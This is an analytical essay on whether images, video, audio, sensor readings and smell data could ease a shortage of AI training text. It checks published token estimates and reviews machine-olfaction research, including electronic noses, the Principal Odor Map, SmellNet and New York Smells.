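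In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. A computer has checked the proof, and a committee of outside experts accepted it in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The committee also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work that the proof relies on.

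AI has kept progressing, so anyone who took "peak data" to mean that it would stall was wrong. Sutskever himself didn't predict a stall. The disclosed sizes of training datasets have hardly changed since April 2025, so more pretraining text is not the obvious explanation for the progress.

But none of this shows that pretraining data was plentiful. Developers who were short of text would have had good reason to turn to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and models would have improved if those methods worked. Developers were also using more computing power. Nobody can observe what they would have achieved with ten times as much good text. Forethought's judgement that a larger internet would have sped up progress in 2025 is plausible but unproven. The Yang–Mills proof also depended on mathematics that people had written down, so practice added to the human record rather than replacing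 it.

### When nobody can check the answer

Both examples come from fields where a computer can check the work. Sceptics can reasonably object that progress there is weak evidence of progress in writing a persuasive brief, managing a team or choosing a research topic. This is a serious objection to relying on reinforcement learning alone, because what models learn from it seems to transfer only weakly to other tasks. But METR finds that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the objection is not decisive.

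The objection is weaker against repetition and rewriting, because neither needs a way to check the finished task. Kim and colleagues measured how well their models predicted ordinary web text, and Wang and colleagues' model improved at reading comprehension as well as mathematics. These methods should help with anything the text covers, but they reuse what is already there, and the gains level off.

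A new modality would have to compete with these gains. If Xu and colleagues' modest gain of 1.3 times held for 100 trillion tokens of filtered web text, roughly the middle of Epoch AI's range, it would be worth 30 trillion extra tokens. If a thousand smell tokens helped a chatbot as much as one token of text, as in the earlier hypothetical example, matching that gain would take 30 quadrillion smell tokens. A developer who only wants a better chatbot would do well to spend money on computing before sensors.

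The case for sensors is stronger where a model lacks an observation or a way to check its work. An electronic nose could detect that a cooking robot had burnt the onions, or that a system controlling a factory's ventilation had left solvent in the air. Developers would then use the readings to score the system's attempts in reinforcement learning, which would require a reliable sensor rather than trillions of stored readings. Training would still be limited by how long cooking and ventilation take, unless someone built a good simulation.

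Better use of data could also make small collections of sensor readings more useful. The diffusion experiments used as few as 25 million tokens, and a new kind of data might reach that size early on. However, those experiments used text, so the result may not hold for smell. Forethought points out that the same learning algorithm can master both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. It expects AI research to produce algorithms that learn from about as few examples as people do. If that happens, a model could learn to recognise a smell from a handful of readings, without a smell dataset the size of the internet.

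## How much unused data exists outside text

Images, video and instrument readings already exist in enormous quantities. Estimates of how much they would add to a training set range from about a trillion tokens to more than a quintillion (a million trillion). For images and video, the main disagreement is over how many text tokens a picture or a second of footage is worth.

Villalobos and colleagues give rough figures for non-text data in an appendix to their 2024 forecast. Epoch AI revisited these figures in a study of whether AI training can keep growing at its current pace until 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) gives larger figures for video. The table shows all three sets, in trillions of tokens.

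| Data | Villalobos and colleagues | Epoch AI's 2030 study | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 300 | about 220 | up to 1,000 |
| Video | 1,350 | about 220 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Audio | no figure | 50 to 100 | no figure |
| Connected sensors | no figure | no figure | 100,000 a year |
| Astronomy and genomics | 1,000,000 at face value | tens, for genomes without duplicates | no figure |

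The figures in the last column may be unreliable. Bengio and colleagues give the range for images as 10⁴ to 10¹⁵ tokens. The lower number is probably a misprint for 10¹⁴, since some models would use 10,000 tokens on ten pictures. Their only source for the image, video and sensor figures is the paper on LAION-5B, a dataset of about 5 billion captioned images. That paper can't support an estimate of the world's video or sensor data.

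They also estimate that there are only 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, which would make video 100 to 1,000 times as plentiful. Video would be 2 to 20 times as plentiful as all the raw text on the indexed web, which comes to 510 trillion tokens.

### What a picture is worth

Epoch AI assumes about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. It counts each second as one image, for a total of about 20 trillion items. The next table keeps this total fixed and changes only the rate.

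| Tokens per item | Where the rate comes from | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | What a tiny image adds to a written description | 60 trillion |
| 22 | A very compact image encoder | 440 trillion |
| 30 | A midpoint between low and high rates | 600 trillion |
| 290 | A less compact encoder | 5.8 quadrillion |
| 1,024 | Models that can redraw the image | 20.5 quadrillion |

The highest total is about 340 times the lowest, with exactly the same pictures and footage.

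The rate of 3 comes from Henighan and colleagues (2020). According to Epoch AI, they estimated that an image adds as much information to a description as two or three more words would. But their images were 32 by 32 pixels, the size of a small icon. An ordinary photograph shows much more, so 3 is best read as a minimum.

The rate of 1,024 comes from Chameleon-34B, a Meta model that turns an image of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens. *Apertus 1.5* still used this rate in October 2026. Its tokeniser, the program that converts images into tokens, replaces each square of 16 by 16 pixels with one code, so an image of that size becomes a grid of 32 by 32 codes. The tokeniser learned only to reconstruct pixels, so the number of codes measures what it takes to redraw the image, including its fine detail, and not how much a model could learn from it.

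The count also depends on resolution. A phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels would come to nearly 47,000 tokens under the same scheme. Shrinking it to 512 by 512 would remove about 98% of those tokens and leave the subject recognisable.

Epoch AI's central rate of 22 comes from an encoder that squeezes an image of 256 by 256 pixels into 32 tokens. The encoder picks each token from a list of 2¹¹ (2,048) codes, while a typical text tokeniser has a list of 2¹⁶ (65,536). A choice from the shorter list conveys 11 bits and a choice from the longer one conveys 16, so Epoch AI scales the number down:

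32 tokens × 11/16 = 22 text tokens

The same adjustment gives about 290 for an earlier encoder, which used 256 tokens and a list of 2¹⁸ codes.

Villalobos and colleagues reached 30 by taking the geometric mean of two extremes, the 3 tokens from Henighan and colleagues and the hundreds that image encoders often use. With 300 as the upper figure, √(3 × 300) = 30. The geometric mean is a sensible choice when the true value could be anywhere between the extremes, but the result isn't a measurement.

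Epoch AI estimates 2 to 290 tokens per image or second of video, which it calls "an extremely rough guess". It also expects the rate to fall as encoders improve. This makes tokens an awkward measure of supply, because better compression would shrink the world's stock of image tokens even if the number of images stayed the same. A low rate may still be the better guide, since a compact encoder has to drop detail that it can do without.

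Counting a second of video as a whole new image probably overstates its value. Epoch AI notes that a high-resolution image is about 2 megabytes, while an hour of video is about 1 gigabyte, or less than 0.3 megabytes a second. By file size, a second of video holds about a seventh as much as a photograph. If an image is worth 22 tokens, a second of video would be worth about 3, and the total for the 20 trillion items would drop from 440 trillion tokens to 250 trillion.

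Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds 500 billion to 1 trillion seconds of public audio, not counting duplicates. Podcasts account for about 350 billion seconds and the songs on Spotify for another 24 billion. Good encoders can store sound at under 1,500 bits a second, or just under 100 tokens a second at 16 bits per text token. This gives Epoch AI's total of 50 to 100 trillion tokens. The rate is hard to reconcile with the one Epoch AI uses for video.

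But a second of video counts for only 22 tokens, a quarter of the rate for audio alone, even though video usually includes sound. The audio rate is the number of tokens needed to reproduce a voice, including its pitch and the echo of the room. A transcript of those podcasts would need only about 3 tokens a second, or about 1 trillion in total.

### Counting the pictures and the footage

Epoch AI's figure of 10 trillion images on the internet is uncertain because it comes from an estimate of how many photographs people take, about a trillion a year, extended over ten years. Villalobos and colleagues used the same source. Many of those photographs are stored only on people's phones, so developers would face the same privacy problem as with private messages.

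Counts of YouTube's footage agree much better. Epoch AI multiplied 14 billion videos by an average length of 615 seconds to get 8.6 trillion seconds. According to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), the research firm Omdia put the total at 280,000 years, or 8.8 trillion seconds, in December 2025. By then the site had 29 billion videos, about twice Epoch AI's count. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, but Omdia's finding that short clips make up over 90% of new uploads would explain why the number of videos grew so much faster than their total length. AI-generated videos, which add no new recordings of the world, are also driving the growth.

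Villalobos and colleagues worked from uploads instead. People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about 950 billion seconds a year. They assumed ten years at that rate and 30 tokens for each second:

950 billion seconds a year × 10 years × 30 tokens ≈ 285 trillion tokens

The paper's text gives 100 trillion tokens for YouTube, which is what a rate of 10 tokens a second would produce. To estimate all the video on the web, the paper divides YouTube's tokens by 7%, the site's share of internet traffic. At 10 tokens a second this gives 1,350 trillion, exactly the published total. At the stated 30 tokens a second, it gives about 4,050 trillion. So either the stated rate or the published total is wrong by a factor of three.

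The division by 7% matters more than this slip. It assumes that the rest of the web holds video in proportion to its traffic, but much of that traffic goes to search engines, shops and news sites. Villalobos and colleagues concede that the assumption may not be exactly true. Epoch AI's later study cites the same 7% but concludes that the internet as a whole probably doesn't hold much more video than YouTube. That seems more reasonable, although it leaves out a lot of footage on TikTok and other sites. Without the division, the corrected video figure falls from 4,050 trillion tokens to about 285 trillion.

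Outside researchers can estimate how many videos YouTube has, but it is getting harder. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tries random video addresses and estimates the total from the share that lead to a real video. YouTube increasingly slows or blocks automated queries like these. The paper attributes this partly to companies that scrape the site for training data.

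Google owns YouTube and has no such obstacle. Omdia analyst Daoud Jackson told Advanced Television that YouTube's content "forms the backbone of Google's video training data for Gemini". Google, then, already uses some of this supply, while its competitors may struggle to collect it.

Even publicly available videos raise privacy questions. Zheng and colleagues found that many people post videos for a few friends or relatives, and that about two thirds of the videos on the site have fewer than 150 views. A developer who collected all 9 trillion seconds would mostly be collecting footage of this kind. It might help a model learn what kitchens and gardens look like, but few of the people in it expected anyone to study it.

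### YouTube counted as speech

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, estimate how much training text the speech on YouTube could provide. In *AI scaling myths*, a post on their blog AI Snake Oil, they start from 150 billion minutes of video, or 9 trillion seconds, which agrees with the other counts. Most of it is material with little or no usable speech, such as music, still images and video game footage. They conclude that a transcript of the whole site would contain far fewer than the 15 trillion tokens in Llama 3's training set. Removing duplicates and poor material would probably cut it by at least another factor of ten, to less than 1.5 trillion.

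They don't show how they arrived at this, but it is easy to check. People speak at 100 to 160 words a minute, according to Villalobos and colleagues, which is 125 to 200 tokens. A transcript of all of YouTube would hold 19 to 30 trillion tokens if somebody talked through every minute, or 6 to 10 trillion if people talked for a third of the time, so the sceptical estimate looks about right.

The images in the same 9 trillion seconds come to about 200 trillion tokens at Epoch AI's rate and over 9 quadrillion at Chameleon's. Even the lower figure is 20 to 30 times the size of the unfiltered transcript.

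Which count to use depends on what the developer needs. In a video about baking bread, the speech gives the recipe and the pictures show how the dough should stretch. A developer training a robot needs the pictures. For a chatbot developer who is short of text, the transcript is the safer measure because it is already text. Villalobos and colleagues also note that the useful information in video may be "overwhelmingly in the spoken words".

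Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI companies train on YouTube transcripts because models can learn from them what spoken conversation looks like, not because of their volume. In terms of the three shortages, YouTube speech fills a gap in coverage but adds little to the quantity of data.

### Telescopes, genomes and cameras

The largest numbers are for what Villalobos and colleagues call "exotic modalities". They cite a 2015 estimate that astronomy and genomics produce several million terabytes of compressed data a year. At about four bytes per token, the ratio for English text in *The Life of a Token* (2026), four million terabytes would be a quintillion tokens, about a thousand times their estimates for text, images and video.

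This conversion treats a byte of telescope data as equivalent to a byte of English text. Villalobos and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this: the data is extremely redundant, it is noisy, and nobody knows how well it would combine with text.

According to Epoch AI, at most 0.4% of the human genome varies from person to person, so a database of a million people's genomes mostly stores the same sequence a million times. Epoch AI estimates that all the genetic and protein data in biological databases, with duplicates removed, would come to tens of trillions of tokens, which is less than its estimates for text or images.

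Noise is a different problem, because compression can't remove it. Compression works by finding patterns, and random flicker in a telescope's detector has none. A noisy image of empty sky can therefore compress to a larger file than a clean picture of a galaxy. If developers counted tokens by file size, they would overestimate how much a model could learn from noisy data.

Villalobos and colleagues also worked out how much video the world could record if it tried. Manufacturers made about 7 billion image sensors in 2020, the chips that capture pictures in phones and other cameras. If every one of them recorded all the time, they would produce this much in a year:

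7 billion sensors × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁷ seconds

This is more than a thousand times their estimate of all the video on the web, and at 30 tokens per second of video it comes to 6.6 quintillion tokens. The calculation counts only the sensors produced in one year, so the number of cameras is not an obstacle.

At 1 gigabyte an hour, the recordings would take up about 61 billion terabytes, so storage would be an obstacle. That is nearly twice the 33 billion terabytes of data of every kind that the world created, captured or copied in a year, according to a 2018 estimate cited by Villalobos and colleagues. Most of the footage would show things like the inside of a pocket or an empty car park. Nobody has made these recordings, but the figure illustrates that people could record far more video than they do, whereas they can't easily write far more text.

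Data from connected sensors, such as thermostats, electricity meters and factory monitors, is somewhere between stored and hypothetical. Bengio and colleagues say these sensors could contribute 10¹⁷ tokens a year, but don't explain how. With 20 billion devices, each would have to supply about ten tokens a minute. That rate is believable, but most of the tokens would be repeated readings, such as an unchanged room temperature. Some of the devices may measure gases or air quality, though none of these estimates gives a separate figure for smell.

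### How much time the extra data would buy

If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's forecast, adding M trillion tokens to the 510 trillion tokens of raw web text delays exhaustion by this many years:

delay = ln(1 + M/510) / ln(2.4)

The formula assumes that filtering removes the same share of the added data as of the text, and that developers can repeat both equally often. It also treats every token as equally useful, so the delays it gives reflect only the amount of data.

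| Data added to the text | Trillions of tokens | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| All speech on YouTube | under 15 | under 2 weeks |
| Images and video at 3 tokens each | 60 | 7 weeks |
| Images and video at 22 tokens each | 440 | 9 months |
| Images and video at 30 tokens each | 600 | 11 months |
| Images and video, as Villalobos and colleagues published them | 1,650 | 1.6 years |
| The same, with video at 30 tokens a second | 4,350 | 2.6 years |
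| Images and video at 1,024 tokens each | 20,480 | 4.2 years |
| A year of connected sensors | 100,000 | 6 years |
| Astronomy and genomics at face value | 1,000,000 | 8.7 years |
| A year of video from 7 billion cameras | 6,600,000 | 10.8 years |

At the more defensible rates, images and video would delay the shortage of training data by a little under a year. Getting a delay of more than four years requires either counting redundant data and noise at full value or counting recordings that nobody has made. Including Epoch AI's figure for audio would lengthen the delay in the 22-token row by only about a month.

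All the delays would be longer if demand grew more slowly, as disclosed dataset sizes since April 2025 suggest it might. If demand grew 1.5-fold a year, images and video at 22 tokens each would last 18 months instead of nine.

Epoch AI is more optimistic in its own summary. It says images, video and audio could plausibly triple the data available for training, but its central figures add 490 to 540 trillion tokens to about 500 trillion tokens of text, which would only roughly double the total. Its full range for all data in 2030 is 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens. To illustrate the high end, Epoch AI adds 40 trillion images and seconds of video, at 100 tokens each, to 2 quadrillion tokens of text, for a total of 6 quadrillion. It then doubles that for growth by 2030, discards 80% as poor quality and assumes training on the rest ten times, which gives about 24 quadrillion.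 Each assumption is possible, but the estimate depends on all of them being favourable at once, and it counts the tenth pass over the data as much as the first.

Developers also couldn't use the largest of these stocks this decade. Epoch AI expects the biggest feasible training run in 2030 to take about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, which would require about 820 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. At 22 tokens per item, Epoch AI's stocks of text, images and video come to about 940 trillion tokens, which would be just enough. A developer who used all the text would still need images and video for about 39% of the training set. That is near the top of the range Epoch AI found in multimodal models at the time, whose training data was 10 to 40% images.

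## Whether smell can be recorded at scale, and what it would teach

The large stocks of unused data don't include smell. Phones record pictures and sound, but no everyday device has been recording smells, so developers can't scrape large amounts of smell data from the internet. They would have to record it, and smell is much harder to record than light or sound.

### Why smell is harder to measure than colour

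Three numbers are enough to describe any colour a person can see. As Markus Meister explains in *On the dimensionality of odor space*, the eye has three types of colour-sensing cell, so a mixture of three lights can match any colour, and colour screens rely on this. Pitch is simpler because it rises with frequency. The nose has about 400 types of smell receptor. Each kind of odour molecule activates its own set of them, and the brain identifies the odour from the combined pattern. Nobody has found a short list of primary odours that a device could mix to produce all the others.

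A molecule's structure is also a poor guide to its smell. *Hierarchies of smell* gives examples in which adding one methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogens) leaves a molecule's odour unchanged, and others in which it removes the odour completely. Molecules with unrelated structures can smell almost identical. Colour is much easier to predict, because a slightly longer wavelength gives a slightly different colour.

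Most everyday smells are mixtures, which don't simply smell like the sum of their ingredients. *Implications for human odor sensing revealed from the statistics of odorant-receptor interactions* estimates how many ingredients mixtures can have before they should start to become hard to tell apart. It assumes about 330 receptor types and treats each one as either on or off, which allows 2³³⁰ patterns. With about 10,000 odorous molecules available, there are more possible mixtures than patterns once each mixture has more than about 35 ingredients, so some different mixtures must produce the same pattern. The estimate roughly agrees with an experiment in which mixtures of many equally strong ingredients became hard to tell apart, an effect known as "olfactory white".

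### How many smells people can tell apart

In 2014, Caroline Bushdid and colleagues estimated that people can distinguish at least a trillion odours, which would be far more than the one or two million colours they can distinguish. Researchers still cite the figure. It appears in *SmellNet* (Feng, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which describes a dataset of smell readings from Liang's group at MIT.

The figure of a trillion odours is extrapolated from a much smaller test. Bushdid and colleagues made mixtures of up to 30 ingredients from a library of 128 molecules and asked 26 volunteers to tell them apart. The volunteers usually could if two mixtures shared less than about half their ingredients. There are about 1.5 × 10²⁹ possible mixtures of 30 ingredients from the library. The researchers divided this by roughly 10¹⁷, the number of mixtures in a cluster too similar to tell apart, and got about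 10¹², or a trillion.

Gerkin and Castro (2015), in *The number of olfactory stimuli that humans can discriminate is still unknown*, reanalysed the same data and found that this method can produce almost any answer. With seven volunteers performing as the original ones did, it gives fewer than 5,000 odours, and with 135 it gives all 10²⁹. The method counts two mixtures as distinguishable when volunteers' success is statistically significant, and a larger sample makes even a slight ability significant. The estimate therefore keeps rising as the data grows, whereas a sound estimate should settle.

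Gerkin and Castro also point out that the formula gives the largest number of clusters that could fit among the possible mixtures, so even if the rest of the method were sound, the result would be "at most a trillion" instead of "at least a trillion". They argue only that the true number can't be determined from this experiment, not that it is small. Meister also rejected the estimate and thought it more useful to ask how many dimensions smell has.

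*Grounding olfactory perception in language* compares several maps of odours that researchers built in different ways and finds that they share much of their structure. One map's coordinates can predict another's with a correlation of 0.85. The nose may therefore respond to a fairly small number of important features, which would make smell easier to learn but leave less to learn from it.

For the supply of training data, the dispute matters less than the huge numbers suggest. If a sniff counts as a choice from a list of odours, and 16 bits count as one text token, as in Epoch AI's sums for images, the possible answers look like this:

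| Odours a person can distinguish | Most bits in one sniff | Equivalent in text tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 12 | 0.8 |
| 1 trillion | 40 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 × 10²⁹ | 97 | 6 |

By the highest estimate, a sniff is worth six tokens, compared with 22 for an image at Epoch AI's central rate. The smell estimates are maximums because they assume that every odour is equally likely, whereas the next sniff in a kitchen usually smells like the last one. They also apply only to human noses.

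### What smell data exists

Researchers have collected three main kinds of smell data, all of them small by the standards of AI training.

The oldest kind of smell data matches molecules with descriptive words such as "creamy" or "grassy", often taken from fragrance catalogues. The collection behind the best-known map of odours covers about 5,000 molecules. A newer benchmark, ODIEU, has descriptions of over 10,000.

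Another kind of data is ratings, where people smell a sample and score it. Andreas Keller and colleagues published a dataset of these in 2017. Feng and colleagues say it has about 10,000 ratings, apparently counting the average score across all the raters as one rating. A different dataset has about 50,000 judgements of how similar two mixtures smell.

The third kind, readings from electronic noses, is the only one a machine can collect without anyone smelling anything. The two main recent datasets are SmellNet and New York Smells (Ozguroglu, Liang et al., 2025). Counting each sensor's output at each moment as one reading, New York Smells has about 6.3 million readings and SmellNet about 3.7 million. Llama 3's training set had about 1.5 million times as many tokens as the two datasets combined have readings. Osmo says it has collected "the largest olfactory dataset in history", but doesn't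 give its size.

### Predicting a smell from a molecule

The 5,000 described molecules were enough for Lee, Mayhew and colleagues (2023) to train a network that predicts which of 138 words apply to a molecule's smell. Their paper, *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception*, uses a graph neural network, which treats a molecule as a set of points (atoms) joined by lines (bonds). Each atom starts with a short description, including its atomic number and how many hydrogen atoms are attached to it. The network repeatedly updates each description using those of the neighbouring atoms, so that the description comes to reflect the structure around the atom. The network then predicts the smell from the updated descriptions.

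The network represents each molecule with 256 numbers just before making its prediction, and these are the molecule's coordinates on the Principal Odor Map. Two molecules that smell of jasmine are close together on the map even if their structures differ, while one that smells of beef is further away.

To test the network, the researchers chose 400 new molecules that differed from its training examples in structure or smell. At least 15 trained panellists rated each molecule's smell twice, using 55 descriptive words. The researchers then dropped 77 molecules, mostly because the smell was weak or the sample was known or suspected to be contaminated. For 53% of the remaining 323, the network's prediction, based only on chemical structure, was closer to the panel's average than the median panellist's rating was. For an older method, the figure was 41%.

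This is a real achievement, though a model can match an average more easily than a person can, as in the word-rating studies. The network did best on smells with a clear chemical cause, such as garlic, which usually comes from sulphur compounds. It did worst on musk, which molecules from at least five structural families can produce. The researchers also built 41 sets of three molecules in which the two with similar structures smelled less alike than a pair with less similar structures. The network predicted this correctly for half of the sets, and the older method did so for 19%.

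The study also shows how hard it is to collect clean smell data. The team chemically analysed 50 of the samples and found that a contaminant caused the smell in 15 of them. Panellists had described one sample as buttery, for example, because it contained traces of diacetyl, which smells of butter. The researchers estimate that nearly a third of all their samples had significant contamination.

The map covers single molecules. It doesn't predict what a mixture will smell like or account for concentration, which can change a smell's character, so it falls far short of describing the air in a kitchen. Osmo offers this map as evidence that machines can learn smell. Three of the study's authors joined the company while the paper was under review and own part of it, as the paper discloses.

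Human ratings of smells can't match the quantity of text used to train language models. Lee and colleagues list about 500,000 molecules that probably have an odour but that nobody has described, and estimate that their panel would need 70 person-years of continuous smelling to rate them all. Rating them on 55 words would produce 27.5 million average scores. Llama 3's training set had over 500,000 times as many tokens.

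Researchers are therefore drawing on chemistry, where data is more plentiful. *A General-Purpose Molecular Foundation Model Transfers Across Diverse Olfactory Tasks* (2026) takes a model pretrained on a large amount of chemical data, fine-tunes it on molecules from the same catalogues Lee and colleagues used, and applies it to several other smell tasks. The paper still identifies data scarcity as the field's main bottleneck.

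### How an electronic nose works

Ozguroglu and colleagues, based mainly at Columbia University, used the Cyranose 320, a handheld device that draws air over 32 sensors, each made of a polymer that conducts electricity. The polymer absorbs molecules from the air and swells, which changes its resistance. Each sensor responds to more than one compound, but they all respond somewhat differently, so the 32 resistances together form a pattern that a model can learn to recognise. The device samples the surrounding air for ten seconds before it samples an object, so that a model can separate the object's smell from the background.

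Feng and colleagues used cheaper metal-oxide sensors. The manufacturers give the channels names such as "carbon monoxide" and "ethanol", but each channel responds to many gases. The carbon monoxide channel averaged 986 for nutmeg and 750 for apple, which doesn't mean that nutmeg gives off carbon monoxide.

These sensors have faults that cameras mostly lack. They drift, so the same air can give different readings a few weeks apart, and temperature and humidity affect them. They can also be slow. In SmellNet, a model's accuracy kept improving until it had 400 to 600 seconds of readings, whereas a camera needs a fraction of a second to take a picture.

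For building a large dataset, the worst fault of electronic noses is that different devices give different readings for the same smell. Ozguroglu and colleagues warn that what a model learns from one type of sensor doesn't easily transfer to another. Developers can train on photographs from thousands of phone models because the phones all store roughly the same thing. Electronic noses have no common format, so a million recordings from ten kinds of device might be more like ten separate datasets than one large one.

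Laboratory instruments give more exact chemical information than electronic noses. Gas chromatography–mass spectrometry (GC-MS) separates a sample into its compounds, then breaks them into fragments and weighs the pieces. *SCENT* (2026) trains a model on mass spectra because signals from electronic noses are unspecific and hard to interpret chemically. However, most GC-MS machines are too bulky to carry around a city.

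### Matching smells to photographs

A smell recording means little by itself, and people are bad at describing smells, so labelling by hand is slow and unreliable. Ozguroglu and colleagues instead attached an iPhone to the Cyranose and photographed whatever they sampled. Over two months they made 60 trips to parks, libraries, dining halls, offices and other places in New York, and recorded 7,000 pairs of smells and images from 3,500 objects.

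They used contrastive training, which needs no labels. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each smell. Training makes the lists similar when the image and the smell came from the same recording and different when they did not. For one smell, the loss is:

loss = −log( exp(s₁/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ) )

Here s₁ is the similarity between the smell and its own image, the sum covers all the images in the batch, and τ is a constant (0.07) that controls how strongly training penalises wrong images that score almost as high as the right one. The loss is low when the smell is much more similar to its own image than to the others. Training also compares each image with many smells.

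The researchers then tested what the networks could recognise from smell alone. The table gives the best result for each task.

| Task | Guessing | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the matching image among 933, with five tries | 0.5% | 17.3% |
| Name the material | 1.9% | 14.0% |
| Name the type of object | 2.0% | 19.8% |
| Name the type of place | 12.5% | 99.5% |
| Tell two species of grass apart | 50% | 92.9% |

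All of these are well above chance, but the score for places is misleading. Recordings from the same trip appear in both the training and test data, and the researchers acknowledge that the networks are mostly recognising air from a trip they have already sampled. The same problem could affect the other scores. A network that could only tell which of the 60 trips a smell came from, and then guessed among that trip's images, would find the right one within five tries about 32% of the time (5 × 60/933). That is nearly twice the reported result, so the image-matching score doesn't prove that the network can smell individual objects. Similarly, a network that recognises the air of a library could often guess "book" correctly without smelling the book itself.

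The labels are also imperfect. GPT-4o identified the objects and materials from the photographs, and the researchers agreed with 84% of the 50 material labels they checked.

The grass experiment is better evidence. Both species grew on the same lawn, and the test used a separate recording session, so the network couldn't succeed by recognising the place. It got 39 of 42 recordings right after training with images, while one trained from scratch on the same kind of readings got 22. Learning to match smells with pictures evidently taught it something useful about smell. However, a traditional method that reduces each recording to 32 numbers scored 90% with the same image training, so the advantage of using the raw readings was only about one recording.

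Tsonis, Wang and Kalogeiton (2026) added language to this method in *What Images Cannot Say*. A photograph of a pizza box may leave out the coffee machine next to it, but the electronic nose picks up the smell of both. They used a model that handles images and text to describe each scene, including smells that were probably present but had no visible source. Then they trained a smell network to match both the photograph and the description.

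With five tries, their network found the right photograph 23.0% of the time, compared with 20.0% for their own version of the Columbia method. This gain is hard to interpret because the Columbia team had reported only 16.5% for the same type of network, so two attempts at the same method differed by more than the 3-point gain. The gain in matching smells to written descriptions was larger, from 8.1% to 11.9%. When weaker models wrote the descriptions, the network did no better at finding photographs than the version without language.

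### Fifty foods and their mixtures

For SmellNet, Feng and colleagues recorded 50 nuts, spices, herbs, fruits and vegetables in a controlled space rather than in natural surroundings. They recorded each one for ten minutes on each of six days, then trained models on data from five of the days and tested them on the sixth.

Their best model identified the substance 63.3% of the time, against 2% for guessing. Much of its success came from a simple way of dealing with drift. They subtracted from each reading the one taken 25 seconds earlier, so that the model's input was the change in the signal rather than the raw reading. For one version of the model, this raised accuracy from 39.9% to 56.1%. Training the model to match its readings with GC-MS data on each food added the other seven points, although this made several other models slightly worse.

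The 63.3% figure is the highest of 32 combinations of model and settings, so it is probably slightly too high. When the researchers held out each day in turn, without the GC-MS data, accuracy averaged 53% and fell to 43.6% on the worst day. The recordings on every day came from the same controlled space and the same sensors, so accuracy would probably fall further in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Mixtures were much harder. The team blended 12 oils and extracts, such as clove, garlic and banana, and asked models to estimate the proportions. The best model's estimates were within ten percentage points 50.2% of the time for recipes in the training data, but only 16.0% of the time for new recipes. Its accuracy at naming the ingredients was 87.9% for familiar recipes and 38.9% for new ones, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

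This failure matters for collecting smell data at scale. If a model can recognise only the mixtures it trained on, no dataset will ever be large enough, since 128 ingredients can form 10²⁹ different 30-ingredient mixtures. Language models, which know smells only from text, also did poorly on unfamiliar mixtures. Sensor readings should help, but SmellNet's 18 hours of mixture recordings were too few, or too crude, to teach a model how ingredients combine.

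### How long it would take to record enough

Suppose a developer wanted 10¹⁴ smell readings, or 100 trillion. That would match the number of tokens in roughly the middle of Epoch AI's range for filtered web text. The time needed on a single device is:

years = 10¹⁴ / (sensors × readings per sensor per second × 31.6 million seconds per year)

The Cyranose has 32 sensors, each with a stated rate of two readings a second, but the recordings in New York Smells contain only 1.4 readings a second per sensor. The table also includes a rate of one reading a second, which SmellNet used for its 50 foods.

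| Readings per sensor per second | Total readings per second | Device-years for 10¹⁴ readings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | about 50,000 |
| 1.4 | 45 | about 71,000 |
| 1 | 32 | about 99,000 |

A hundred thousand devices could therefore finish the job in six months to a year. That would be an enormous project for a field whose main datasets come from one or two devices at a time, but it isn't absurd. If phones had electronic noses, the readings would accumulate quickly.

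But most of those readings would be nearly identical. An electronic nose on a kitchen wall would record the same air for most of the day, and its 32 sensors respond to overlapping sets of molecules, so even simultaneous readings partly repeat one another. The Cyranose produces 448 readings in ten seconds of sampling. If people can distinguish a trillion odours, identifying one takes 40 bits, or about 2.5 text tokens. On that basis, the 448 readings would contain as much information as 2.5 tokens, and collecting the equivalent of 100 trillion tokens would take about 13 million device-years instead of 71,000.

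This discount is very rough because it applies a disputed estimate of human smell to a machine. It could easily be too small, since it assumes that every ten-second sample contains a new odour unrelated to the one before. For the samples to vary nearly that much, somebody would have to carry the devices from place to place, as the Columbia team did, and preferably record what else was there. Robots might eventually do this as part of other work.

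### What smell data is good for

Machine smell has practical uses regardless of these quantities. Researchers have used the Cyranose to measure food quality, recognise bacteria, detect fires and look for signs of disease. Others have used smell sensors to detect explosives. Perfume makers could use the Principal Odor Map to search hundreds of thousands of unfamiliar molecules without smelling each one.

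Some of the proposed uses are more speculative. Multisensory Intelligence's *AI for Physical Understanding*, a page from Liang's group, suggests that machines could smell hormones, stress and early signs of cancer. SmellNet contains foods and flavourings but no samples from patients, so it can't show whether such detection would work. Ozguroglu and colleagues point out that a device that could smell illness might also reveal people's health without their consent.

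Small, specialised models can handle many of these jobs. The model that identified SmellNet's 50 foods has 2.4 million parameters, about 1/30,000 as many as Chinchilla. A factory that wants to detect spoiled meat needs good recordings of spoiled meat from its own sensors, and gains little from a chatbot trained on unrelated smells.

No study appears to have trained a general-purpose model on smell readings and tested whether it became better at anything else, so it is unknown whether smell data would improve reasoning, programming or writing. Tsonis and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that, as far as they knew, nobody before them had even combined smell-sensor signals with both images and text.

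In the existing experiments, other kinds of data always helped models with smell, not the reverse. Photographs helped a network tell two grasses apart by smell, written descriptions helped another match smells to scenes, and chemical data helped models recognise foods and predict odours. To ease a shortage of text, smell data would have to improve models at other tasks, which these experiments neither show nor rule out.

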